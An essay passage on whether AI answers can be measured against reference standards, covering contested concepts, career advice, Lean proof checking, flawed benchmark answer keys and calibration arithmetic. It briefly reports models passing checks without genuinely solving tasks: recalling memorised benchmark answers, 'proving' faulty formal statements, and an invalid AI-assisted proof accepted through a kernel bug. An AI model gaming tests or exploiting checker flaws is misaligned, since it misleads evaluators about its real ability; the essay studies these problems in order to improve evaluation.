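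A reference standard is useful only if it has the same property that the instrument will measure elsewhere. The temperature of a national institute's triple-point cell, for example, is the same kind of quantity as the temperature of a clinic's refrigerator. Robert Mislevy, who works in educational measurement, writes in his foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences* (2023), by Mari, Wilson and Maul, that a physical measurement connects one local event to regular relationships that hold across times, places and people. He explains that this connection allows laboratories to calibrate local measures to a common scale. Being a good answer may not be a property of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers agree on little about what sorts of things are measurable, so they offer no settled test for deciding.

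### Concepts without fixed boundaries

The best account of how a property can fail this requirement comes from social science. In *Measurement*, Cartwright and Runhardt (2014) begin by asking whether the fighting in Syria was a civil war. People call conflicts as different as the American War of Secession and the one in Colombia civil wars. These conflicts have a family resemblance. Each shares some features with some of the others, but probably no set of features is common to all of them, and some civil wars have more in common with other kinds of conflict than with each other.

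Cartwright and Runhardt call ideas like this *Ballung* concepts, from a German word for a dense cluster. They take the term from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who doubted that strict laws like those of physics could connect such concepts.

Researchers who want to count civil wars still have to decide what qualifies as one. The most common definition requires fighting inside the country, active participation by the government, effective resistance from both sides and a minimum number of deaths. There is no natural minimum, and the choice affects the findings. Researchers find a small correlation between civil war and ethnic diversity at some thresholds and none at others. They must also decide whose deaths count. One widely used database began with military deaths only and later added civilian deaths for civil wars.

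Poverty raises the same difficulty. A researcher can define it as living on less than $2 a day, as earning less than two thirds of the national median income, or by a list of conditions that includes clean water, schooling and housing. Sri Lanka and Costa Rica have at times had higher life expectancy than is typical at their level of national income, so a measure based on income alone makes their people look poorer than they were. Cartwright and Runhardt conclude that, for the most part, no definition is the correct one, and that the best choice depends on the researcher's purpose.

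Mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagreed, but physicists eventually had a theory that showed which measured temperature more accurately. If Cartwright and Runhardt are right, no later theory will show that $2 a day is a better measure of poverty than access to clean water.

### Questions that stay open

Leah McClimans, a philosopher of medicine, found a related problem in questionnaires about patients' quality of life. She borrows the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's distinction between exam questions and genuine questions. A teacher who sets an exam already knows the answers, and a student cannot reply that the question was the wrong one to ask. Someone who asks a genuine question does not know the answer, and may learn from the reply that the question needs changing. Standardised questionnaires have questions whose meanings are fixed in advance, as in an exam, even though researchers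 admit that they understand quality of life only imperfectly.

Patients often run into this problem. One respondent had to say yes or no to a statement about taking tablets to help her sleep. She took them for cramp, but they also helped her sleep, so she did not know what to put. Another could walk half a mile to the garden centre but not back, because the way home was uphill.

McClimans's fullest example is cataract surgery. In British Columbia, about 30% of patients on the waiting list scored 91 or more out of 100 on a questionnaire about everyday visual tasks, which suggested that they hardly needed an operation. The ophthalmologist Lorne Bellan then questioned 149 patients in Winnipeg who had scored the full 100 and were still waiting for surgery, and found that 108 had symptoms the questionnaire did not cover. When he contacted the patients again, 105 had had the operation, and three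 quarters of those said their vision had improved markedly. The questionnaire had left out some of what impaired vision meant to these patients, and the researchers learned this only by asking them an open question.

McClimans concludes that researchers should keep interviewing some patients for as long as a questionnaire is in use, and revise its questions based on what they hear. In *Understanding Patients’ Voices*, a review of McClimans's 2024 book, Walker reports that McClimans calls this "ongoing coordination". On Walker's account, McClimans thinks that quality of life can be measured, and that differences in how patients interpret it make this possible because they are a source of knowledge about it.

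The claim that open-ended answers cannot have a reference standard therefore goes further than any of these philosophers do. Cartwright and Runhardt also count the classification of a conflict as a genuine measurement. All three were writing about social and medical measurement, so applying their points to a chatbot's answers extends their work.

### Advice on whether to change career

Suppose a 41-year-old accountant with two children asks a language model whether she should retrain as a nurse. The model writes a 500-word answer that gives the length and cost of the course, estimates how much her income would fall, describes shift work, and advises her to keep her job for now and volunteer on a hospital ward for a few months.

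An answer key for career advice would have to contain the right advice, and it is hard to see what would make one piece of advice right. "Good career" is a Ballung concept. Pay, security, interest, hours and colleagues all count, none is essential, and people combine them differently. Two accountants with the same savings and family circumstances could reasonably receive opposite advice.

The question may not be the right one either. The accountant may be asking about nursing because her father died in a hospital last spring, or because she dislikes her new manager. A good adviser might ask what has changed recently, and the conversation might turn to finding a different employer instead of a different profession. The adviser's first reply would probably count as a failure to answer under a key written in advance.

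Waiting to see how things turn out does not solve the problem, because the accountant will change too. Health researchers call this response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three forms of it: changes in people's internal standards, in their priorities, and in how they define what they are rating. Researchers call the first "recalibration", which is another use of the word. If the accountant rated her working life at 6 out of 10 before the move and at 8 after five years as a nurse, the two numbers may not be on the same scale. McClimans would not correct the later number back to the old scale, because the change in what she values is part of the result.

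Good confidence calibration here doesn't show that a model's advice was good. Suppose a model advises 100 people to change career and gives each an 80% chance of being glad they did, and 80 of them later say they are. If most people come to terms with whatever they choose, 80 of the 100 might have been just as glad if they had stayed in their old careers. As with Tal's pneumonia patients, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise.

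### Vouching for the adviser

Critics who reject a reference standard still have to explain how anyone can reasonably rely on an open-ended answer. They can point to how societies treat experts. Nobody checks each sentence a doctor speaks against a standard. Instead, medical schools examine students, licensing boards admit doctors and can expel them, patients can sue, and colleagues review one another's cases. In negligence claims, courts in English-speaking countries generally ask whether a competent practitioner could reasonably have given the advice, not whether it turned out well. That test suits the accountant's question, which may have several reasonable answers.

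Licensing an adviser is like accrediting a laboratory, except that an accredited laboratory also has calibrated reference standards, and comparisons with other laboratories can reveal its errors.

Whether this model fits software depends partly on whether a chatbot's output is testimony, the philosophers' term for what people learn from someone's word. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) argues that people already treat it as testimony in most domains. They challenge a chatbot and accept its corrections, but they only check a thermometer for calibration. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", because the usual theories require a speaker with intentions whom others can trust and hold responsible.

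Others deny that a language model's output is testimony. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if the people it deals with can impose sanctions on it, and that fine-tuned language models do not meet this condition. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but not a speaker's standing, because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility.

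Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a practical conclusion from the same thought. They compare AI outputs to the squawk of a parrot, an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. The parrot has learned to squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can use the squawk as a sign of red things, much like an instrument reading, but the parrot has not claimed anything. They conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Whether someone is in a position to do so usually depends on their social standing, such as membership of a professional association or a record of sound judgement. If the output is wrong, those who accepted responsibility cannot defend themselves simply by saying that the machine said so.

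Sparrow and Flenady do not require the person who vouches to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that this person has watched it over time and found it reliable. But to find it reliable, they have to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. With the parrot, anyone can look at the colour. With career advice, the person vouching has to rely on their own judgement of each reply, which a reference standard was meant to support. The arrangement makes someone answerable for that judgement but does not make it more accurate.

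In the accountant's case, that person might be a careers adviser whose service offers the chatbot and who regularly reads a sample of its replies. This would probably protect the accountant better than a high benchmark score, because the service would have a reason to notice bad advice and she would have someone to complain to. But it would not give her a probability that the advice is right. The engineer who needed a 75% chance of being right could not get that figure from a licence either, because a licence shows only that an adviser met the entry requirements and can lose the right to practise.

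Examinations may also tell less about a model than about a person. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* points out that patients assume a doctor has touched a body before. A written medical examination can leave out such experience because candidates get it elsewhere in their training, but a model may pass the same examination without that training. A flaw in one widely used model can also affect everyone who asks it a similar question, whereas a poor careers adviser misleads perhaps a few hundred clients a year. Companies now sell audits and certificates for AI systems, but auditors would also need some way to judge the advice.

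### Checking part of the answer

Those who think reference standards can be built have three replies, and each of them works for part of the career example.

An evaluator can split the 500 words into claims and check each one, as *FActScore* does. Suppose the reply contains twelve claims, nine of them checkable, including the length of the course, its cost and the starting salary of a nurse. If all nine are true, the accountant has learned something valuable, since a wrong figure for the cost could ruin her plans. But a second reply that contained the same nine facts and advised her to resign tomorrow would score nine out of nine too. The score also doesn't count omissions, so neither reply would lose points for failing to mention that night shifts would clash with her childcare.

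Cartwright and Runhardt describe a similar trade-off in social measurement. A government can publish a table of indicators for poverty or social exclusion instead of a single figure, as the European Union does for social exclusion. A table preserves detail, and they think it is generally a good way to represent a Ballung concept. Its main disadvantage is that it rarely allows comparison, because one country ranks above another only if it does better on every indicator.

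A rubric lists things a good reply should do and assigns points to each. It can catch omissions, for instance by giving points for asking about childcare, and both people and language models can apply it. The weights are hard to choose, for example when graders score replies on both practical information and attention to the accountant's own circumstances.

| | Practical information | Personal circumstances | Total with weights 60:40 | Total with weights 40:60 |
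|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Reply B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Reply A scores higher with the first set of weights, and reply B with the second. Cartwright and Runhardt find that, for concepts of this kind, generally no set of weights makes sense in every application. Adding the scores is also doubtful, because scores like these may give only an order, as Rockwell hardness does.

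A rubric also reflects what its writers think is important. Walker gives the example of quality-of-life questionnaires for epilepsy, which clinicians designed to cover physical functioning, employment and seizure frequency. Research with people who have epilepsy found that they were more concerned about stigma and privacy. Careers advisers could make the same mistake, so clients should help to write the rubric. Even then, the reply asking the accountant what had changed recently would earn few points unless the writers had anticipated it. They could add it afterwards, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. WHO can keep the size of the unit when it replaces a batch of ampoules because the substance has not changed, but when a rubric changes because its writers now understand good advice differently, nothing equivalent stays the same.

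**Narrowing the domain.** An evaluator can replace the accountant's question with one that has a definite answer, such as whether she meets the course's entry requirements or whether her savings would cover three years on a lower income. This is the best reply for anyone who wants a real reference standard, because an institute could build a chain for such questions much as it could for triage, but it leaves the accountant's original question unanswered. It also agrees with Martina Paul's advice to metrologists to keep the domain narrow.

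Social scientists also narrow their concepts. Cartwright and Runhardt give the example of research on civil wars, which found little effect of ethnic diversity on civil wars in general. Some scholars then defined a narrower category, ethnic civil war, and reported that diversity does make those wars more likely. The narrower concept was better for prediction, but it no longer covered civil wars in general. A narrow measure misleads when it keeps the broad name. A certificate for "career advice" based only on questions about entry requirements would mislead the accountant even if every figure on it were correct.

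Narrowing a definition can also favour some people over others. American officials adjusted the consumer price index because more people were shopping at discount stores. The change affected everyone whose benefits followed the index, so elderly people and poor veterans who could not get to those stores lost out. An institute that defined good career advice as advice that leads to higher pay within two years would similarly disadvantage people who want shorter hours.

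### How much the check leaves out

A supporter of reference standards can accept all of this and still argue that the unchecked part is small in many uses. An evaluator could estimate it by giving the same 100 replies to several qualified judges who weigh pay, family and satisfaction differently but defensibly, and counting the replies on which their verdicts differ. If the replies concern entry requirements, perhaps 2 in 100 would get different verdicts. The sampling margin for 100 answers is much larger, at about 8 points, so a user would lose little by ignoring the disagreement.

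If the replies concern whether to change career, 40 might change. The VIM uses "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that remains because the quantity isn't defined in enough detail, which no better instrument can reduce. A metrologist could include the 40 in the result as definitional uncertainty, but the result would then be too uncertain to use. A critic would object that "uncertainty" implies a right answer that the judges are missing, when they may simply value different things. Both would agree that nobody should issue a certificate in this case.

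Supporters and critics would disagree more at 10 or 15 changed verdicts. A supporter might report a wide margin, while a critic might suspect that the count is too low. The count includes only the considerations the judges thought of, and the cataract questionnaire looked complete until somebody asked the patients what it had missed. How much this matters depends on the use. A college that offers a chatbot to help school-leavers find courses could reasonably accept a check on facts and entry requirements. But the accountant who is about to resign needs to know whether the advice suits her, which such a check would not cover.

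## What can serve as the reference: proof checkers, recorded outcomes, answer keys and judges

Career advice is an extreme case. Evaluators mostly test a model's confidence on questions that already have a reference for deciding which answers count as right, but they seldom say how good that reference is. To judge a reference, a reader needs to know what determines the correct verdict, how often the recorded verdict is wrong, and who keeps a record that others can inspect.

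### Proof checkers

In mathematics, the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the steps before it. Many recent AI proofs use a checker called Lean. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking, so the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether a reader finds it convincing.

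On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have read that in a day, but the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026).

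Their checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard's first question was whether the Lean statement has the same meaning as the conjecture mathematicians write in ordinary language. He also asked if Lean can compile the code without errors, if the result is a proof of that exact statement, and if the proof exploits a bug in the checker. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers put the statement alone in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof.

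Using several checkers is sensible because kernels have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the Lean kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the fault to a missing check in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week before the report.

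Two checkers with unrelated bugs should almost never fail on the same proof by chance, but a person or a model searching for weaknesses may find an invalid proof that both accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lawrence Paulson, who has spent decades building proof software, is sceptical of using independent checkers as a precaution. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. According to de Moura, an up-to-date nanoda would have caught this error.

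Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so an imperfect instrument helped to establish a better one, much as in the history of thermometry. The volunteers used con-leche and its translation into another programming language to check the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

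A checker's error rate is therefore close to zero. Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended claim, so people still have to read it. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The false statement still compiles, because compiling a statement does not prove it.

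The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. But the certificate covers only what the volunteers compared. Torres describes the release as a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions, while the certificate is for the original hypothesis as Mathlib states it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, is much longer and depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who said they had carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

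Formal statements sometimes fail to match the informal ones they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day. According to Buzzard, none of the three had Lean code.

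Test sets for theorem-proving models are less reliable. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) audited a widely used collection of competition problems and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited five such collections, including miniF2F, and sorted the faults by type. Some statements omit a requirement, which makes the problem easier. Others contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a model can "prove" them without solving the problem. Subtraction can also change a problem's meaning without causing an error, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

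A formal proof also establishes only the theorem, not any written argument that came with it. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can repair a mistake or take another route, and Lean will accept the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. Somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference. But if a model gives the written proof as its answer and states 90% confidence in it, Lean may have checked a different argument.

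Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for them until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. Most people will rely on those who ran the check. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Customers of a national metrology institute also rely on others' work, and usually have less chance of repeating it.

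Proof checkers are also limited as a reference for confidence calibration because they give a verdict only when somebody produces a proof. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a conjecture and nobody proves or disproves it, that prediction can't be included in a reliability diagram. The conjectures that do get settled are probably easier than the rest, so a model's calibration on them may be weak evidence of its calibration on the others.

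### Forecasts settled by events

Outside mathematics, recorded outcomes are the most reliable reference. If a model forecasts whether a bill will pass or a river will flood, no annotator has to decide the right answer. The answer also cannot have leaked into the model's training data, because it does not exist when the model makes its forecast.

The question may still be unclear. Suppose that in October 2026 a model gave a 5% chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November. The answer was yes if a proof checked in Lean counted, and almost certainly no if journal publication was required. If a public announcement was enough, a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo, which appeared at about the same time as Alpöge's proof, would also have counted, although Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The model's forecast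 would have looked foolish or sensible depending on which of these rules applied.

The size of the error thus varies with the question. For "Will at least 0.25 mm of rain fall in this gauge tomorrow?", almost the only source of error is the gauge. "Will the economy shrink next quarter?" depends on official figures that statisticians may revise for years, so a forecast scored on the first release may later prove to have been scored wrongly. The body that collects the figures usually documents them well, but whoever sets the question has to publish, before the event, which figures will settle it and on what date.

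Forecasts of related events also give less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts at 80% confidence, in ten groups of ten, and each group concerns a single election or a single drought. If the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the share that come true grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin of error, which is 8 percentage points for 100 independent forecasts, becomes about 15. To get the smaller margin, an evaluator has to find more unrelated events and wait for their outcomes.

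### Answer keys written by experts

Most tests can't rely on later events to supply the answers, so people decide on the answers in advance. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish the annotator, who labels the test set beforehand, from the evaluator, who judges a model's outputs afterwards. When a test uses a written answer key, the annotator's labels determine which outputs count as correct, and any errors in the labels stay in the key until someone looks for them.

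The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that AI developers used for about eighteen months to show progress. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. The answer key is a set of automated tests taken from the change that repaired the bug. A fix counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

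In 2024 OpenAI found that the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. It had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of developers at 93 and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were still faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain ranked the benchmark among the best public tests of coding agents, though they noted that it covered mainly simple fixes in familiar projects.

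In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a model fails if it solves the problem but gives the function a different name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the report. For example, one report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

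The 59.4% covers only tasks OpenAI picked that a strong model kept failing, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had one model question three others about each task, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the report for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that remembers such details can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

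The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review fixes for 95 of the tasks. The maintainers reviewed changes written by five models, along with the original human fixes so that METR could check how strict the maintainers were. They would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the tests. The tests check whether particular behaviour is right, but a maintainer also cares whether the change is fit to keep, which is closer to what a company buying a coding assistant wants to know. This gap is a case of what Tal calls label-matching.

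OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later retracted the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. This is probably also a minimum, since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault they cited most often was insufficient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. SWE-Bench Pro therefore marks some wrong answers as right and some right answers as wrong.

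These audits were possible because the tasks have a public history, which many test sets lack. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and report that it is often hard to trace who made a dataset, when and how. They also note that "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface to hold a levelling rod. A surveyor could check the groove by measuring its height again, but checking a dataset of unknown origin is harder.

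### Panels of experts

A panel can judge an answer that nobody anticipated, such as a fix that uses a differently named function. Its collective judgement decides the verdict, and disagreements among its members give some idea of the error. Suppose two engineers each misjudge one answer in ten, independently of each other. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they give the same verdict on 82% of answers. An evaluator who observes 82% agreement can therefore infer that each engineer is wrong about 10% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong on 2.8% of answers with three such engineers and 0.9% with five.

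This arithmetic assumes that the experts do not share mistakes, and SWE-bench Verified gives a rough test of that assumption. Three developers reviewed each of the 1,699 original tasks, and at least 82 faulty tasks reached the final 500. Even if all 1,199 excluded tasks were faulty, all three reviewers missed at least 82 of 1,281 faulty tasks, or 6.4%. If one objection was enough to exclude a task, and the reviewers missed faults independently, each reviewer must have missed at least 40% of the faults, since 0.4³ = 0.064.

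More plausibly, the three reviewers tended to miss the same flawed tasks. A test that demands a particular function name may look reasonable to anyone who has read the original fix. The engineers who audited the tasks in 2026 also knew that a strong model kept failing these tasks, which the earlier reviewers did not know. A fourth reviewer in 2024 would probably have helped less than giving the three reviewers some correct fixes that the tests had rejected.

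A panel's procedure matters too. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own view from the task, the tests and the original fix before they saw the automated analysis, and they escalated disagreements for further review. An engineer who had read the analysis first might have gone along with it. Others can check a panel's work more easily if it publishes its instructions, individual verdicts and how it settled disputes, rather than only the final label.

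Some disagreement will remain even when everyone works carefully. In *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system for checking proofs that students write in ordinary language, experts reviewed more than 1,100 steps and found only four too ambiguous to call right or wrong. Steps in a mathematical proof are among the most clear-cut written answers, so panels that judge medical or legal replies will probably find a much larger share ambiguous.

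### Language models as graders

A panel is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model grade the answers, as Artificial Analysis does in *AA-Omniscience*. The verdict then depends on the grader's instructions and on a training process that outsiders cannot inspect. As with the triage grader, evaluators have to compare the model's verdicts with those of experts to measure its error.

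The LeanSide experiment made such a comparison on 137 student proofs. Software translated each student's reasoning into Lean, and an expert group reviewed the proofs by hand. The experts judged 56 proofs fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 sound but incomplete. The system seldom passed a flawed proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct ones as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Lean is very unlikely to have rejected a valid formal proof, so these errors presumably arose in the translation. If a language model had written these proofs, its true success rate would have been 41%, but the recorded rate would have been about 30%.

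The SWE-Bench Pro audit allows a similar comparison. AI agents investigated the 286 suspect tasks under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken, while the engineers confirmed 249. For the kinds of fault the agents identified, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The agents were especially likely to miss tests that let incomplete fixes through. They gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. The model-based review erred towards approving the key, whereas the system in LeanSide erred towards rejecting correct proofs, so a grader's bias in one setting does not predict its bias in another.

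Carro and colleagues recommend that a grader should not be the model it grades or come from the same family, because models tend to favour their own outputs. The order in which a grader sees two answers can also affect which it prefers. Comparing graders from different companies is a useful but limited check. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to judge whether test questions were relevant to a user's purpose, and found a correlation of 0.795 between its judgements and those of a Google model. They also asked ten practitioners to judge the tool's results, with three people rating each question. This human study is better evidence because people are less likely to share a language model's blind spots.

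A model grader is in some ways easier to document than a panel. An evaluator can record the exact model version and instructions, then run the grader again. But if the developer withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the grading.

### What errors in the reference do to measured calibration

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the reference flips 5% of verdicts at random, the answers counted as right will be 95% of the right ones, which is 85.5% of all answers, and 5% of the wrong ones, which is another 0.5%. The model's measured accuracy is then 86%, and it looks overconfident by 4 points.

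In general, if p is the true share of right answers and e the rate of flipped verdicts, the recorded share is

s = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With e = 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model would produce the following results.

| Stated confidence and true share right | Recorded share right | How the model appears |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | Overconfident by 4.9 points |
| 90% | 86% | Overconfident by 4 points |
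| 70% | 68% | Overconfident by 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | Calibrated |
| 10% | 14% | Underconfident by 4 points |

The distortion is worst for the answers users most want to rely on. At 99% confidence, the model is wrong once in a hundred answers, but almost six appear as failures in the record. No model, however good, could score more than 95%. Fitting temperature scaling to these results would make a calibrated model underconfident, much as correcting rain forecasts to match a faulty gauge would make them less accurate.

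A larger test makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 answers, the sampling margin around 86% is about 7 points, so an evaluator would give little weight to a 4-point gap. With 2,000 answers, the margin is about 1.6 points, and the evaluator would report with some assurance that the model is overconfident.

If the flips are random and their rate is known, the evaluator can undo them with p = (s − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.86 back into 0.90. But if the rate is known only to lie between 3% and 7%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 88% to 92%. The formula also assumes that the reference rejects correct answers at the same rate as it accepts wrong ones. If the 16% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI found faulty rejected every correct fix, a model that fixed 90% of the bugs would score about 76%, and the evaluator would need to divide by 0.84 instead.

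Shared errors are more dangerous because they make the model look better than it is. Suppose another model is right on 85% of items, and on another 5% it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It scores 90%. If it states 90% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated although it is overconfident by 5 points. It also appears more accurate than the first model, which is right on 90% of items but scores 86%. The key has the same error rate in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on whether a model's errors match the key's.

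A model may share the key's errors because it saw the test during training, as with SWE-bench Verified, because it learned from the same websites the annotators consulted, or because a language model from the same family did the grading. Neither the calibration error nor the Brier score can detect this, because both treat the recorded verdicts as correct. Detecting it requires a better reference, applied to a sample that includes answers on which the model and key agree.

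### What would turn an answer key into a reference standard

To serve as a reference, an answer key would first need a stated uncertainty. This should cover the rate of wrong verdicts, how well that rate is known, and whether the errors lean in one direction. Direction matters because a key that rejects correct answers needs a different correction from one that flips verdicts at random. SWE-bench Verified would have been far more useful with an accurate figure. Even users who accepted the estimate of 5–10% would have underestimated its faults.

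The answer key's origin would need documenting too. For programming tests, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail should include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would show how much of a model's result depends on faulty items. If experts wrote the key, the trail would also include who they were and where they disagreed.

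An independent group should then compare the key with its own verdicts, as METR's maintainers did. Detailed records of past tests can show the group where to look first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question with each model's response and score, and presents a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, its key is worth rechecking. This method cannot find an error that the strong models share with the key, because the scores on that question then look normal.

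Future models will probably train on any questions that are published, so access needs control. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* considers this objection and regards it as manageable. OpenAI took a stricter view after its audit, and recommends writing tests privately and carefully protecting anything posted publicly. If only accredited assessors see the current questions, the institution that keeps them can still publish each question, with all the responses to it, after retiring it. Outsiders could then audit an answer key only after people had relied on it, but they could compare its stated error rate with the rate they found and decide how far to trust the institution's next key.

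## Whether a calibration holds for new questions and new model versions

Even an answer key without errors would show only how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy on the questions in the key. Users will ask other questions, often of a later version of the model. A thermometer calibrated in a laboratory bath is also used elsewhere, such as in a clinic's refrigerator, but metrologists can explain why the calibration still applies there.

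### Why a thermometer's calibration carries over

A standard platinum resistance thermometer, like the laboratory's reference in the clinic's chain, contains a coil of very pure platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. The resistance is typically 25.5 ohms at the triple point of water and increases by about 0.1 ohm per degree.

According to NIST's guide to its calibration service for these thermometers, the laboratory calibrates one for use between 0 °C and 30 °C by measuring its resistance at only two temperatures, the triple points of water (0.01 °C) and gallium (29.7666 °C). Two are enough because the international temperature scale already gives the curve for pure platinum in terms of W, the resistance at a given temperature divided by the resistance at the triple point of water. The laboratory only has to find how far the thermometer departs from that curve.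 Over this range the departure is a × (W − 1), so it has to determine only the coefficient a. A calibration up to 661 °C requires four fixed points and three coefficients.

The formula applies only if the platinum is pure enough for W to reach at least 1.11807 at gallium's melting point and the coil is free of strain. NIST also states a temperature range for each calibration, and 100 °C is outside the range of the two-point version.

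A knock can strain the coil and change its resistance, but by roughly the same proportion at every temperature. Suppose a jolt during shipping raises the resistance at the triple point from 25.500 to 25.501 ohms. A user who keeps dividing by the old value will get readings about 0.01 °C too high, but measuring the triple point again and dividing by the new value removes most of the error.

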